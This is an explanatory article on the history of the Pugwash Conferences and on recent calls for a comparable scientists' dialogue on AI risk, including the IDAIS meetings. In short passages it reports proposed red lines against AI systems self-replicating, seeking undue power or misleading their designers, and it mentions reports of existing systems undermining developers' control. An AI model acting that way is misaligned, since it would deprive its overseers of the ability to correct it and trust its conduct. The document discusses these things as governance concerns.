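# "Pugwash for AI": calls for a scientists' movement on AI risk modelled on nuclear arms control

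## What the Pugwash Conferences were and how much they changed

A "Pugwash for AI" would be a series of unofficial meetings at which AI scientists from rival countries, above all the United States and China, discuss the dangers of AI and then report what they learn to their governments. The model is the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs, which since 1957 have brought together scientists from opposing blocs to discuss nuclear weapons. Admirers say the conferences helped bring about the arms control treaties of the Cold War, but historians disagree about how much they helped.

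### The Manifesto and the first meeting

On 9 July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell read the Russell–Einstein Manifesto at a press conference in London. Eleven people had signed it, nine of whom held Nobel Prizes. Albert Einstein had signed shortly before his death that April. The signatories included the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie, a communist, and Russell, who was firmly anti-communist, but only one, Leopold Infeld of Poland, lived in the Eastern bloc. They were alarmed by the hydrogen bomb, which the United States had first tested in 1952, and warned that a war with such weapons could end the human race. They asked governments to settle their disputes peacefully and scientists of all political persuasions to meet and assess the danger.

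Another signatory, Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist in Britain, did much of the work of arranging that meeting. He was the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, on grounds of conscience. A plan to meet in India collapsed with the Suez crisis. The organisers declined the shipowner Aristotle Onassis's offer to pay for a conference in Monaco and accepted money from Cyrus Eaton, a Canadian-American industrialist who wanted to host the scientists in his birthplace, the town of Pugwash, Nova Scotia. Twenty-two scientists from ten countries met there in July 1957. The historians Kraft and Sachse (2020), in *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, count four from the Soviet Union.

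### How the conferences worked

That December the founders set up a Continuing Committee of five, including Russell, Rotblat and the Soviet physicist Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn. From then on the committee ran nearly everything, including choosing the locations, setting the programme and inviting the guests, often on a personal recommendation. Pugwash had no members to speak of, so a "Pugwashite" was someone who had been to a conference, and being invited once did not guarantee another invitation.

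Participants came as individuals, "representing nobody but ourselves" in Rotblat's phrase, and were not to tell outsiders who had said what. They circulated papers beforehand and spent three to five days together in a good hotel. The committee kept small rooms free and organized banquets, concerts and walks to encourage unplanned conversations. By 1967 some 430 scientists had attended at least once. The leaders saw much more of one another because the committee met two or three times a year, and a few friendships formed across the blocs.

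The discussions could affect arms control only if they reached governments, so the organisers wanted participants to pass ideas on quietly to officials they knew at home. In the early 1960s Western governments also began sending their own people, including the American strategist Henry Kissinger. Diplomats now call this kind of exchange Track II diplomacy, meaning unofficial talks between people from rival states who speak for themselves and not for their governments, while official talks are called Track I.

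Pugwash may also have been what political scientists call an epistemic community, a network of experts, often spread over several countries, whose shared understanding of a problem can shape what governments do. Emanuel Adler applied the idea to nuclear arms control in a 1992 article in the journal *International Organization*, and described Pugwash as a "switchboard" through which the experts made and kept their connections. Kraft and Sachse think "epistemic community" fits Pugwash only in part, because it was also a go-between for governments that wanted to sound each other out.

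### The test ban, 1960–1963

Verification, or checking that the other side is keeping an agreement, was the obstacle to a ban on nuclear tests. An underground explosion can look much like an earthquake on a seismograph, so the Western powers wanted inspectors on Soviet soil. In August 1960, according to Time's *Test Ban Chronology*, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year, while the United States wanted 20. The Soviet Union withdrew the offer in November 1961, saying that the West only wanted to send in spies, and two months later it walked out of the Geneva talks after 353 meetings.

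Jerome Wiesner attended the Pugwash conference in Moscow in 1960, a few weeks before he became President Kennedy's science adviser. He then told the State Department that the Soviets were willing to work with Kennedy on a test ban. The historian Paul Rubinson recounts this in a chapter of Kraft and Sachse's *Science, (Anti-)Communism and Diplomacy* (2020). He also quotes a letter Wiesner wrote in 1987, more than two decades after the events, which called the Soviet contacts "very important to me" in the effort to get the ban. But the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961, and in the Senate hearings of 1963 conservative senators said that the Soviet scientists in Moscow had lied to Wiesner.

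In 1962, three American and three Soviet scientists attending that year's Pugwash conference proposed a way round the inspection problem. Engineers would place sealed, unmanned seismic stations, soon known as "black boxes", in earthquake zones to record suspicious tremors without a foreign inspector. Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, told the House of Commons that the West would gladly use the boxes if they brought an agreement nearer. The Federation of American Scientists reported that by March 1963 the Soviet government favoured them as the solution to the impasse, while American officials saw them as a supplement to inspections.

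The evidence of influence is good up to this point, since a joint proposal by scientists from both sides became a Soviet negotiating position within months. But the proposal did not produce the treaty. The Soviet Union went back to its offer of three inspections, the Americans lowered their demand from 10 to 12 inspections down to seven, and the talks stalled, as The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* reported that spring. In August 1963 the two powers and Britain signed a Partial Test Ban Treaty that prohibited explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. The black boxes were meant to police underground tests, so the one concrete proposal that anyone can trace to Pugwash concerned the part of the problem that the negotiators gave up on.

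The boxes may still have had an indirect influence by persuading some Western officials that Moscow would accept foreign equipment on its territory and was bargaining in earnest, but that is an inference. Many other pressures also favoured a treaty. Declassified American papers published by the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, show officials worrying about world opinion, their allies and the spread of nuclear weapons to more countries. Pugwash was also not the only private channel, since the American editor Norman Cousins carried messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev from October 1962 until the treaty was signed.

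### Missile defence, 1964–1972

The second case is stronger, and it concerns an idea more than a device. In the early 1960s both superpowers were working on anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs), which would shoot down incoming warheads. Some American scientists had concluded that these defences would make everyone less safe. They would speed up the arms race, because the cheapest way to counter a defence is to build enough warheads to overwhelm it. They would also tempt each side to fire first in a crisis, because a defence that could not stop a full attack might cope with the weakened retaliation of an enemy that had already lost much of its arsenal.

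This seemed strange to most Soviet participants. Defending one's own cities seemed plainly good, and Soviet military planners still hoped to strike first if an American attack looked imminent. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista used Russian archives and interviews to trace what happened next in *Unarmed Forces* (1999). In January 1964, the month of a Pugwash conference at Udaipur in India, the head of the Soviet delegation was deeply sceptical of the American argument. Later that year, after more informal meetings with Americans, he was noticeably more receptive to it. The evidence is the recollection of two American scientists who saw him before and after. Other accounts of his views differ somewhat, but it seems likely that he changed his mind.

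Much of the persuading took place outside the big conferences, in private visits and in a Soviet-American study group on disarmament that had grown out of Pugwash. These smaller meetings would probably not have happened without the acquaintances people had made at the larger ones. At a Pugwash conference in 1967, a leading Soviet scientist argued for limits on missile defence and a Soviet military man argued against them, and news of the dispute reached the political leadership. That December, Soviet officials sat in on a meeting of the study group.

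The next step, from the scientists to Leonid Brezhnev and the handful of colleagues who decided the matter, is poorly documented. Evangelista shows that the Soviet Pugwashites had personal and institutional ties to these men, but there is very little direct evidence of what the scientists told them. Soviet policymaking was so secretive that the lack of evidence does not prove much either way. In the official arms talks, Soviet representatives did argue that missile defences are destabilising, and Evangelista takes this as a sign that the scientists had got through to the leadership. But the diplomats could equally have heard the argument from the Americans across the table and repeated it because they knew the Americans would receive it well.

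In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the ABM Treaty, which banned nationwide missile defences and allowed each side two sites, one around its capital and one at a missile base. They cut this to a single site each in 1974. The Soviet leaders may have signed even without the scientists' influence, because they wanted an arms control success with Washington and their own engineers had been having trouble building a defence that worked. If Brezhnev already believed that the technology was hopeless, the Soviet Union gave up almost nothing by signing, and no physicist needed to argue for the treaty. Evangelista thinks that enough optimism about missile defence remained in Moscow for the scientists' argument to have made the difference. The dispute depends on what a few men believed about their own weapons programme around 1970, and the available papers are not enough to settle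 it.

Adler's article supports half of this account. Adler writes that an American community of strategists and scientists developed the theory of arms control, won over their own government, and then helped spread the idea to the Soviet side. Evangelista agrees that the idea moved in this direction. In a later essay, the introduction to Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues (2019), *Article Review Forum No. 852*, he writes that the Soviet participants did not at first accept the logic of mutual deterrence and that the Americans worked hard to persuade them. For both scholars, Pugwash helped spread an argument that others had already made. Its admirers sometimes claim more for it, but this was still a considerable service in a country where the government controlled what people could read and whom they could meet.

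### How much credit

The most generous recent account comes from Christiansen and Simonen (2025), in *Dialogue Across Divides*, a book written to preserve the memory of the organisation's work. They say that Pugwash helped lay the groundwork for the test ban, the ABM Treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, the bans on biological and chemical weapons and the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Yet in the first sentence of the same chapter they refer to the organisation's "modest impact on world politics". Rotblat and Pugwash shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize for their "efforts" to reduce the part played by nuclear arms in international politics. Supporters often cite the prize as proof of success, but the committee did not credit them with any treaty.

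Some claims about Pugwash's influence are based on little more than resemblance. Pugwash (1964) wrote in its newsletter that there was "little doubt" its discussions had inspired a disarmament proposal the Soviet foreign minister made at the United Nations in 1962, and pointed to how closely the ideas discussed at its conferences matched those at the official talks in Geneva. But people working on the same problem at the same time often arrive at the same ideas. There is better evidence that Pugwash contributed to diplomacy over the Vietnam War, which was outside its work on nuclear weapons. At a Pugwash meeting in Paris in June 1967, participants worked out a formula for halting the war's escalation, and two Frenchmen with connections to Ho Chi Minh then served as go-betweens for Washington and Hanoi. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary at the time, later said that these contacts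 had prepared the way for the peace negotiations.

Historians who have worked through the organisation's papers are more reserved. Kraft and Sachse point out that Pugwashites preferred to handle delicate business by word of mouth, so the discretion that made the meetings useful also left little evidence to check. They would rather stop asking about influence in the narrow sense, and suggest that Pugwash's survival is one measure of its usefulness. It is a weak measure, because survival shows that people found the meetings worth attending, which they might have done even if the meetings changed no policy.

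Kraft and Sachse also doubt that science enabled anyone to set politics aside. Participants postured along bloc lines at every stage, most of all in a crisis. The founders often said that scientists shared a common language and could put aside their national allegiances for a few days. Kraft and Sachse treat this claim as a useful myth that persuaded people to take part and helped keep them involved when relations soured.

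The two sides also had different relationships with their own governments. Communist governments picked their delegates for political reliability, briefed them beforehand and questioned them afterwards. This made the Soviet scientists less free but gave them access to the Kremlin, whereas a Western scientist with a good idea might have no official to take it to. Evangelista calls this the "paradox of state strength". The Americans could criticise their government openly but had a harder time getting it to listen, although some were hardly outsiders. The historian Benjamin Wilson has described arms control scientists who were being paid by weapons makers.

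In the United States, Eaton's money became a liability. He praised the Soviet Union in public, and in 1960 he accepted the Lenin Peace Prize. The following year a Senate subcommittee under Thomas Dodd published a report that portrayed the conferences as an instrument of Soviet propaganda. The American group stopped taking Eaton's money and in 1963 applied to about thirty foundations instead. According to Rubinson, at least twenty-two of them gave nothing, and early in 1967 the group's fundraisers went back to Eaton to ask for $10,000.

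Access to the White House shrank as well. Kennedy used to send the conferences a greeting. In September 1964 Wiesner and a colleague requested one from Lyndon Johnson for a conference in Czechoslovakia, but the national security adviser turned them down. A State Department official noted privately that a message might hurt the president in an election year. A few months later the department's senior Soviet specialist complained that the same conference had simply endorsed Soviet policy. By 1967 the physicist Richard Garwin, who had attended for years, thought the conferences had "accomplished almost nothing", apart from educating some very important people.

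Garwin's exception may best summarize what Pugwash did. The American group was losing its standing in Washington from 1964 to 1967, while the argument against missile defence was spreading among Soviet scientists. So if Pugwash affected the ABM Treaty, it did so mainly through the Soviet scientists' access to their own leaders, and less through the Americans' standing with theirs. For the test ban, the useful connection was on the American side, through Wiesner's access to Kennedy, which lasted until Kennedy's death.

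Pugwash gave scientists on both sides a way to meet when they had almost no other, and it probably changed the minds of some influential Soviet participants. The record does not show that it produced either treaty. In both cases the leaders already had reasons to want an agreement. This fits the observation by the physicist Klaus Gottstein and the lawyer Nele Matz, in *Political problems facing governments in using scientific advice* (2007), that most politicians listen to experts only when the advice agrees with plans they already have. The ABM Treaty is the likeliest case of Pugwash tipping a decision, but that claim depends on conversations in Moscow of which almost no record has come to light.

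## Who has called for an AI Pugwash, and what they want

People who ask for a "Pugwash for AI" want at least three things. Some want a public manifesto like the one Russell read out in 1955. Others want a closed series of talks between scientists of rival states, like the Pugwash conferences themselves. Still others want a looser, broad movement that includes companies and civil society.

### The calls, 2019–2026

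The idea predates the phrase "Pugwash for AI". Maas (2019), in *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?*, drew lessons from the control of nuclear weapons, including that organised communities of experts can get arms control started. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues (2020), in *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance*, applied the same idea to AI in general. They answered the objection that powerful states and companies have little reason to do what academics agree on by noting that experts had influenced governments before, on nuclear weapons and the ozone layer. They also pointed to Google, which decided in 2018 not to renew a Pentagon contract after more than 4,000 employees signed a letter of protest. Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh later named Pugwash as a precedent in an interview for *The Bumpy Road Toward Global AI Governance*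 (Gabbott, 2023), saying that American and Soviet scientists had kept sharing their views even when their governments barely trusted each other.

In July 2023, *AI's Pugwash Moment* (Slaughter and Chehadé, 2023) made a broad call for a "new Pugwash Movement". Anne-Marie Slaughter had been head of policy planning at the US State Department, and Fadi Chehadé had run ICANN, the body that coordinates internet addresses. They wanted scientists, technologists, philosophers, ethicists and humanitarians from every continent to agree on a framework for governing AI. Since scores of initiatives already existed, the movement would mostly connect the people behind them and make sure the measures took effect.

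Most of their essay is about institutions, for which it lists four jobs: spreading useful technology, harmonising regulation, making development safe and managing geopolitical risks. For safety, they favour a body that gathers evidence of harm, as the UN's climate panel does, and an institution with the power to act on that evidence. For regulation, they want many linked networks like those that run the internet. They say very little about managing geopolitical risks, the job closest to what Pugwash did, so they seem to have borrowed the name more for Pugwash's ambition than for its method.

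Nine months later, Chehadé had changed his mind about whom to invite. In *Scientists inspired the right guardrails for nuclear energy*, Chehadé (2024) called for a conference of no more than two dozen scientists from the main AI countries, free of commercial and geopolitical pressure. His model was Geoffrey Hinton, the AI pioneer who left Google to speak freely. Chehadé argued that governments were too slow and companies too busy competing, so scientists should write the rules, companies should adopt them voluntarily, and governments should legislate only where that failed. He thought this approach had worked for nuclear technology, the internet and DNA research, where biologists agreed on safety guidelines at the 1975 Asilomar conference in California. His account fits Asilomar fairly well but not Pugwash, which passed ideas to governments and never wrote rules for anyone to adopt.

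By September 2024, Nathan Gardels thought an AI Pugwash already existed. *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* (Gardels, 2024) gave that role to the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings of Chinese, Western and other AI scientists that began in 2023. Gardels co-founded the Berggruen Institute, whose building in Venice had just hosted the group, so he was not a neutral observer. He argued that corporate money and fears about national security had put AI in the hands of "the most ambitious and least cautious", and that only "disinterested scientists" who knew the technology from the inside had the moral weight to push back. Their moral weight has an effect only if the public hears from them, so the format Gardels admires is a closed meeting that issues public manifestos.

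Other scientists have already issued a manifesto. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent figures, including ten Nobel laureates and scientists at the leading AI companies, urged governments to agree on red lines, things that AI systems or their developers must never do (Malay Mail, 2025). One of their examples was putting an AI system in command of nuclear weapons.

The business writer Greg Satell does not call for a new Pugwash in his April essay *Can Artificial Intelligence Be Governed* (Satell, 2026), though the essay has led some to count him among those who do. He cites Pugwash and Asilomar only to show that scientists used to raise the alarm about their own inventions, which he thinks Silicon Valley's executives will not do while the profits are so large. He asks for well-designed institutions but does not specify their form.

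Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, also mention Pugwash just once, but they want something closer to it. They work at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, and wrote for a machine learning conference. They argue that arms control has reduced catastrophic risks before, but that its diplomats and inspectors are not ready for military AI, and that AI researchers must help lead the search for the new methods it will require. Their best example is from the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside, so inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons. Nobody has an instrument that can show whether an AI model would escalate a war. Fujimoto and Benz want researchers to work on that, and to meet arms control specialists,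 diplomats and soldiers at venues where they can talk openly. They also suggest that advanced AI models might take part in these expert communities.

Pugwash itself joined these calls in July 2026, when it helped organise a three-day gathering of laureates, nuclear experts, religious leaders and people from the AI industry on the papal estate at Castel Gandolfo (Pugwash, *Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War*, 2026). The resulting Rome Declaration, *Humanity at the Threshold* (Global Nobel Laureates Assembly, 2026), calls for a coordinated slowdown of the most advanced AI development, a treaty against the reckless use of AI in nuclear command, and a bar on fully automated self-improvement by AI systems unless people can monitor and halt it. It is the closest thing so far to a Russell–Einstein Manifesto for AI, and it closes with a line from the original: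 "remember your humanity, and forget the rest". The day before the gathering, Pugwash held a much smaller consultation of 20 specialists, who discussed, among other things, what the control of nuclear and other weapons could teach people who want to govern AI (Pugwash, *Rome workshop on AI and Nuclear Weapons*, 2026).

### The argument behind the calls

Most of these proposals rest on the same four premises, whether or not their authors spell them out:

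1. The danger is common to all sides.
2. Scientists from rival countries can agree about it.
3. Their unofficial talks can produce ideas that governments adopt.
4. Governments will not manage this alone.

The evidence for the first premise is good for accidents. In the statement Gardels prints, the Chinese and Western scientists at the Venice meeting agreed that loss of human control over AI, or its malicious use, could be catastrophic for all humanity. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), R. David Edelman, who has spent seven years in a Track II dialogue on AI and national security, discusses shared worries about AI-enabled cyber and biological attacks. The premise is weaker for weapons, because an AI system that wins battles benefits one side at the other's expense. It is also unclear how widely Chinese companies share the fear. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Topics for track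 IIs* notes that senior figures at several American AI companies have repeatedly warned of catastrophe, and reports fewer known warnings from Chinese company leaders. That may be because Chinese executives say less in public.

ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues argue that people can agree on the same practical rule for different reasons, and that much of the distrust between China and the West comes from misunderstanding. Gabbott gives the example of a 2017 Chinese plan, which Western commentators read as a bid for domination, partly because a translation had China becoming "the world's primary AI innovation center". The former diplomat Fu Ying says the plan meant one centre among others. Fu Ying has an obvious interest in that milder reading, but the plan's wording was ambiguous. Research ties have also held up better than official ones. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground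 for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026) describes joint work on AI governance that has grown during the political freeze, while the two governments coordinate on neither regulation nor enforcement. This is only limited evidence that scientists can agree, since those who accept invitations to such work are probably the ones most inclined to agree.

The third premise has less support than a reader might expect from the number of citations. Guest, Aird and Heide (2023), in *International AI safety dialogues*, cite both Maas and ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues for it. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues cite Adler's article on Cold War arms control, as do Fujimoto and Benz. Much therefore depends on one reading of one case, and the least documented part of that case is how Soviet scientists influenced Soviet leaders. Asilomar offers separate support, because it shows that governments will listen to scientists: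 the US National Institutes of Health and similar bodies abroad adopted its recommendations. But it shows very little about scientists from rival states. Guest and colleagues count only 12 of its 139 participants from countries that were not American allies, and six of those were from Switzerland.

The fourth premise needs updating. When Slaughter and Chehadé wrote, it was plausible that Washington and Beijing would not discuss AI safety at all, but in May 2026 they agreed to start new talks on it (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). A summit in Washington that September ended without a formal AI agreement. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports, however, that American officials had announced plans for a line on which the two governments could report AI incidents. In mid-November, *Can the United States and China Manage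 AI Risks* (Al-Sayed, 2026) still described such a channel as something the two presidents might discuss. The official talks are moving slowly, and scientists could still supply them with technical ideas, as they did with the black boxes in 1962.

### The fullest design

Guest and colleagues published their guide for organisers on 31 October 2023 through the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They have in mind a meeting of people from American and Chinese institutions, most with a technical background and none representing a government. Participants would discuss the risk of catastrophe from "misaligned" AI, meaning systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend.

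They draw their advice mainly from Pugwash, but also from Asilomar and a set of AI ethics workshops that has brought together participants from East and West since 2019. None of the three fits well. Pugwash is decades old and had few Chinese participants, Asilomar had few participants from rival states, and the workshops do not focus on catastrophe. The authors fill the gaps with handbooks on Track II diplomacy, which deal mostly with violent conflicts, and with their own work on AI governance. They admit to limited experience with dialogues of this kind, and their "best practices" are educated guesses.

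They cite Eaton's funding as a warning. They want money to come from foundations without strong ties to a political party or to a hawkish or dovish line on China, and they would invite both hawks and doves. Participants should be free to use what they hear but not to reveal who said it. Organisers might also withhold some participants' names, although a public summary carries less weight if nobody knows who was there. Asilomar, by contrast, admitted journalists, and its main organiser, Paul Berg, thought this had protected the conference from looking like a cabal.

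Guests from third countries could make the meeting feel less like a contest between two powers. But most countries with leading AI experts are American allies, so Beijing could see a wider guest list as strengthening the American side. Among the ten countries that produce the most AI research, India is the only one besides the United States and China that is not a clear American ally. The guide suggests inviting people from neutral or China-friendly countries, even though this would mean somewhat less expertise, and meeting somewhere like Singapore or Switzerland.

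Guest and colleagues also want plenty of technical discussion, because technical questions have right answers more often than policy questions do. People who solve a technical problem together may also find it easier to talk about policy afterwards. Their suggested topics include licences for the largest training runs and safety tests before release. In one survey of 51 experts, 98 per cent agreed that AI companies should assess the risks of powerful models before deploying them. The respondents all seem to have been Western, so participants in a dialogue could find out whether Chinese experts agree.

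The guide warns that such meetings could do harm, because talk of how dangerous AI might become can make people want it sooner. Its authors have repeatedly seen listeners react this way. They advise facilitators to keep the conversation on accidents and away from military uses. That is sensible for a first meeting, but it rules out the subject that Fujimoto and Benz consider most urgent and that dominated Pugwash's discussions.

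Participants also risk political backlash. Critics may accuse them of dealing with an adversary, and officials may suspect them of running a private foreign policy, as happened to some American Pugwashites. The guide's remedies are to make clear that everyone speaks only for themselves, to avoid discussing the wider relationship between the two countries, and to invite people from other places and with different political views.

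Guest and colleagues also worry that scientists might reveal how to build stronger AI. That could speed up development, give more people access to dangerous systems, and make institutions reluctant to send anyone. Organisers can forbid technical specifics, invite people who will respect that rule, and leave out researchers who work on the most advanced systems. Guest and colleagues think the risk is easy to exaggerate, since scientists can publish any discovery they want to share and will keep the rest from rivals. They concede that someone might discuss unpublished work.

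These precautions conflict with the advice to be technical. A conversation about concepts reveals less but is also less likely to produce anything as concrete as a sealed seismic station. One option is to choose topics by how much discussing them would reveal. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) compares four areas of safety research on this basis. Some safety techniques also make models more capable, as training on human feedback did, and tests of whether a model can help someone build a biological or nuclear weapon may involve state secrets. Chow's article suggests why Chinese institutions might be cautious too. The former American officials in it recommend government talks on AI safety partly because Washington would learn about Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities.

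## The attempts so far: the International Dialogues on AI Safety and others

On 31 October 2023, the day Guest and colleagues published their guide for organisers, a group of Chinese and Western scientists released a joint statement from just such a meeting. One of the guide's authors, Fynn Heide, had helped to set it up. It was the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), and it had taken place earlier that month at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. (Gardels puts it at Bletchley Park, where the British government opened its AI Safety Summit the day after the statement came out.)

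### From Ditchley Park to London

Four scientists convened the meeting. Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Stuart Russell teaches at Berkeley, and Ya-Qin Zhang is a Tsinghua professor and former president of the search company Baidu. Their partners were the Ditchley Foundation, a non-profit called FAR.AI, and Russell's research centre, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI). Heide and a colleague, Conor McGurk, later founded the Safe AI Forum, which runs the series. The forum began as a FAR.AI project and is now a separate non-profit, according to *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025). The dialogues have received foundation money, as the guide had recommended. Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists two grants for them,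 $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026.

Nineteen people signed the Ditchley statement, four of them from Chinese institutions. The statement, which appears in CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), asks governments to require registration of AI models above a certain capability level, including open-source copies, and outside audits of the developers. If a system crossed a red line, its operators would have to shut it down immediately, along with every copy. The signatories also wanted developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. They did not say what the red lines should be. CHAI names no official who received the statement, though its release on the eve of the summit was plainly meant to reach the governments gathering there.

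The red lines came at the second meeting, in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024, which the Safe AI Forum held with the Beijing Academy of AI, a research institute. Geoffrey Hinton joined the group there. Of the 24 signatories, 13 came from Chinese institutions or companies, including the chief executive of the AI developer Zhipu and the head of research at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) opens with an appeal to history. It says that scientific and governmental coordination in the depths of the Cold War "helped avert thermonuclear catastrophe", and that humanity needs to coordinate again. It does not name Pugwash, and by sharing the credit between scientists and governments it claims less than Pugwash's admirers often do. It then proposes five red lines:

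- No AI system should copy or improve itself unless people have expressly agreed to it and are helping.
- No AI system should take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence.
- No AI system should substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
- No AI system should be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or comparable harm.
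- No AI system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines.

The rule on deception protects the other four, because a safety test is worthless if the system can fool the people running it. But somebody would have to decide when a gain in power is "undue" or help with a weapon "substantial", and the signatories asked for research on how to test whether a system has crossed the lines. They put the burden of proof on developers. As a penalty, they proposed making a country's access to global markets depend on its AI rules passing an international audit.

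On the second day the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of the developer 01.AI. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the organisers' own announcement, reports that the officials "expressed enthusiasm" but does not name them. Their enthusiasm may have been politeness, so the report shows that the scientists had access to senior officials but little more.

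At the Venice meeting that September, the scientists turned to enforcement. The 31 signatories of its statement wanted national AI safety authorities to sign emergency agreements covering model registration, incident reporting, contingency plans, and "tripwires", or warning signs that would trigger those plans. Developers of the most capable models would have to make a convincing case for a model's safety before releasing it, and independent auditors would check their work. The third proposal was for research into verification, which was also the purpose of the black boxes of 1962. States would need ways to check what developers, and perhaps other states, say about the safety of their systems. The scientists wanted many governments and philanthropists to fund this research so that everyone would find the results credible.

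The audience in Venice was less powerful than the one in Beijing. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) says the audience included former heads of state, but Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, is the only one among the signatories.

The fourth meeting took place in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025, with two local research institutes as partners. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists 32 signatories, including Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh, who had named Pugwash as a precedent two years earlier. The subject was deception, which had been a hypothetical danger in the Beijing red lines. The scientists now gave examples of existing AI systems undermining their developers' attempts to control them. They called for mandatory safety evaluations, research into systems that are safe by design,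 and red lines that outsiders can verify, with an international body to coordinate the checking. Afterwards they again took their statement to senior Chinese officials and technology executives. The hosts had their own reasons for welcoming the meeting. In Yicai Global's *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*, Yao presents Shanghai as a future world centre of AI safety governance.

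The fifth meeting, planned for early 2026, took place in London somewhat later than the organisers had hoped. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reported it on 3 June. All four founders attended, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative co-hosted. Earlier statements had dealt heavily with AI systems escaping human control, but the London declaration is mainly about people using AI to attack others. The signatories warn that within a year, people with minimal technical skill will have access to some cyberattack capabilities that only states have now, and that biological misuse will follow soon after. They ask states to recognise this as a common threat, protect critical infrastructure and strengthen the safeguards on the most advanced models.

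Changing the subject was probably shrewd. The US and Chinese governments may disagree about whether AI could escape control, but neither wants criminals or terrorists to be able to shut down its power grid. Tsinghua University mentions no session with officials in London.

### How IDAIS compares with Pugwash

IDAIS is still about the size of the first Pugwash conference. Its first four statements had 58 signatories between them, six of whom signed all four: Bengio, Yao, Russell, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, Heide and Adam Gleave, the head of FAR.AI. Pugwash had involved hundreds of people by the end of its first decade. IDAIS has met five times in under three years, less often than the Pugwash committee alone used to meet. The Safe AI Forum does some work between meetings, such as a visit Heide led to Tsinghua in March 2026. But IDAIS has no publicly recorded equivalent of the small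 Soviet-American study group where much of the persuading over missile defence took place.

IDAIS differs from Pugwash most in publicity. Pugwash relied on participants to carry ideas home quietly. IDAIS also talks behind closed doors, but it ends by publishing a statement with the signatories' names, so the public and journalists can see that prominent Chinese scientists share the concern. The statement can contain only what thirty people from rival countries are all willing to defend at home. None of the IDAIS statements is as narrow as the black-box proposal, which came from six people and dealt with one technical obstacle.

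Several signatories work for AI companies. They include people from Zhipu, ByteDance and the Shanghai developer StepFun, and Sam Bowman of Anthropic, who signed in Venice and Shanghai. Their involvement makes IDAIS less independent, a complaint critics have also made about Pugwash's arms control scientists, but it brings in people who could act on the advice. American companies are less well represented, and nobody signed any of the first four statements as an employee of OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

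Former officials have also become regular participants. Fu Ying, the former Chinese diplomat, signed three of the first four statements. A few signatories had current government ties. One in Venice was a senior manager at Singapore's media and technology regulator, and two in Shanghai worked at a research academy under the Chinese industry ministry.

IDAIS has had better access to the Chinese government than to the American one. The scientists met senior Chinese officials in Beijing and again in Shanghai, while the organisers report no comparable session with serving American officials, and none of the five meetings took place in the United States. They may have briefed people in Washington without announcing it. On the public record, though, IDAIS resembles Pugwash during the missile defence debate, when Pugwash had better access to the Soviet leadership than to the White House.

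### Pugwash and the Nobel laureates

Pugwash still exists, and it has taken up AI through its work on nuclear weapons. In January 2025 it co-hosted a webinar, "Autonomous Armageddon", about building AI into nuclear weapons systems. That July it co-hosted an assembly of Nobel laureates at the University of Chicago. Pugwash's *Nobel Laureate Assembly for the Prevention of Nuclear War* (2025) describes it as the first such assembly devoted to the nuclear threat. AI came up there mostly as a hazard in nuclear command systems, along with remedies such as requiring two people to approve an action and giving leaders more time to decide. Pugwash has also held a meeting in Beijing on nuclear risk and disruptive technologies.

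Pugwash's most substantial work on AI so far is the consultation in Rome on 13 July 2026. The specialists there doubted that keeping a human "in the loop", the usual reassurance, would be enough. If an AI system chooses what information a commander sees and frames the options, the commander may approve a launch without really making the decision. The participants wanted decision-makers to have independent assessments and enough time to reject a machine's recommendation. They also saw uses for AI in arms control, such as analysing satellite images or spotting possible nuclear tests. Pugwash reports the view that rules should focus on particular military uses of AI rather than on all AI development. One option the participants identified was an international body to set standards.

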